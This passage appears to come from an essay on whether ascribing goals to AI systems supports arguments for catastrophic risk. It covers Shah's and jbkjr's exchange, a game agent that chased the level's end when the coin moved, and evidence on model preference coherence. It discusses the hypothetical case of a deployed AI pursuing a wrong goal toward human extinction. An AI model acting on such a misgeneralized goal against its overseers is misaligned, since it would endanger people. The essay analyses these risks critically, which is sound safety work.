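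According to those arguments, a system will do something new after its release, with results as bad as human extinction. The usual explanation is that the system is an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" only means that ascribing goals to the system has predicted its behavior well, this explanation rests on situations people have already observed, none of which involved human extinction. It doesn't show why ascribing the same goal would still predict the system's behavior in such a different situation. Shah thought the reason would have to come from elsewhere, such as how the system works internally, the kinds of solutions training tends to produce, or trends across successive systems.

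The essay's author, who writes as jbkjr, replied that a forecaster can require an account of a system's goals to predict its behaviour in new kinds of situation as well as explain its past behaviour. The forecaster would therefore want the account to match the real causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which requires further assumptions about how the system works. The author accepted that these assumptions are necessary, but saw them as additions to the intentional stance, which still clarifies what people mean by an agent and so helps to show what else is needed to argue that such systems are dangerous. Shah agreed with all of this.

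Because they agree, the case for ascribing a goal depends on evidence about why the goal would carry over to new situations. In the video game, "it wants the coin" predicted the agent's behavior correctly on every level until the coin moved, so a perfect record is weak support without such evidence. Bennett could appeal to evolution and learning to explain why an animal that runs and swims after its food will probably dig for it too. For a trained network, the explanation has to come from its training, but training rewarded the game agent equally for seeking the coin and for seeking the end of the level.

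Larger models have fewer cycles in their preferences, and more capable models have stronger preferences between tasks. Neither trend shows that these preferences increasingly govern what models do outside the choices used to measure them. Slama and colleagues leave open whether larger models' more coherent preferences lead them to act on those preferences more or make no difference to how they act.
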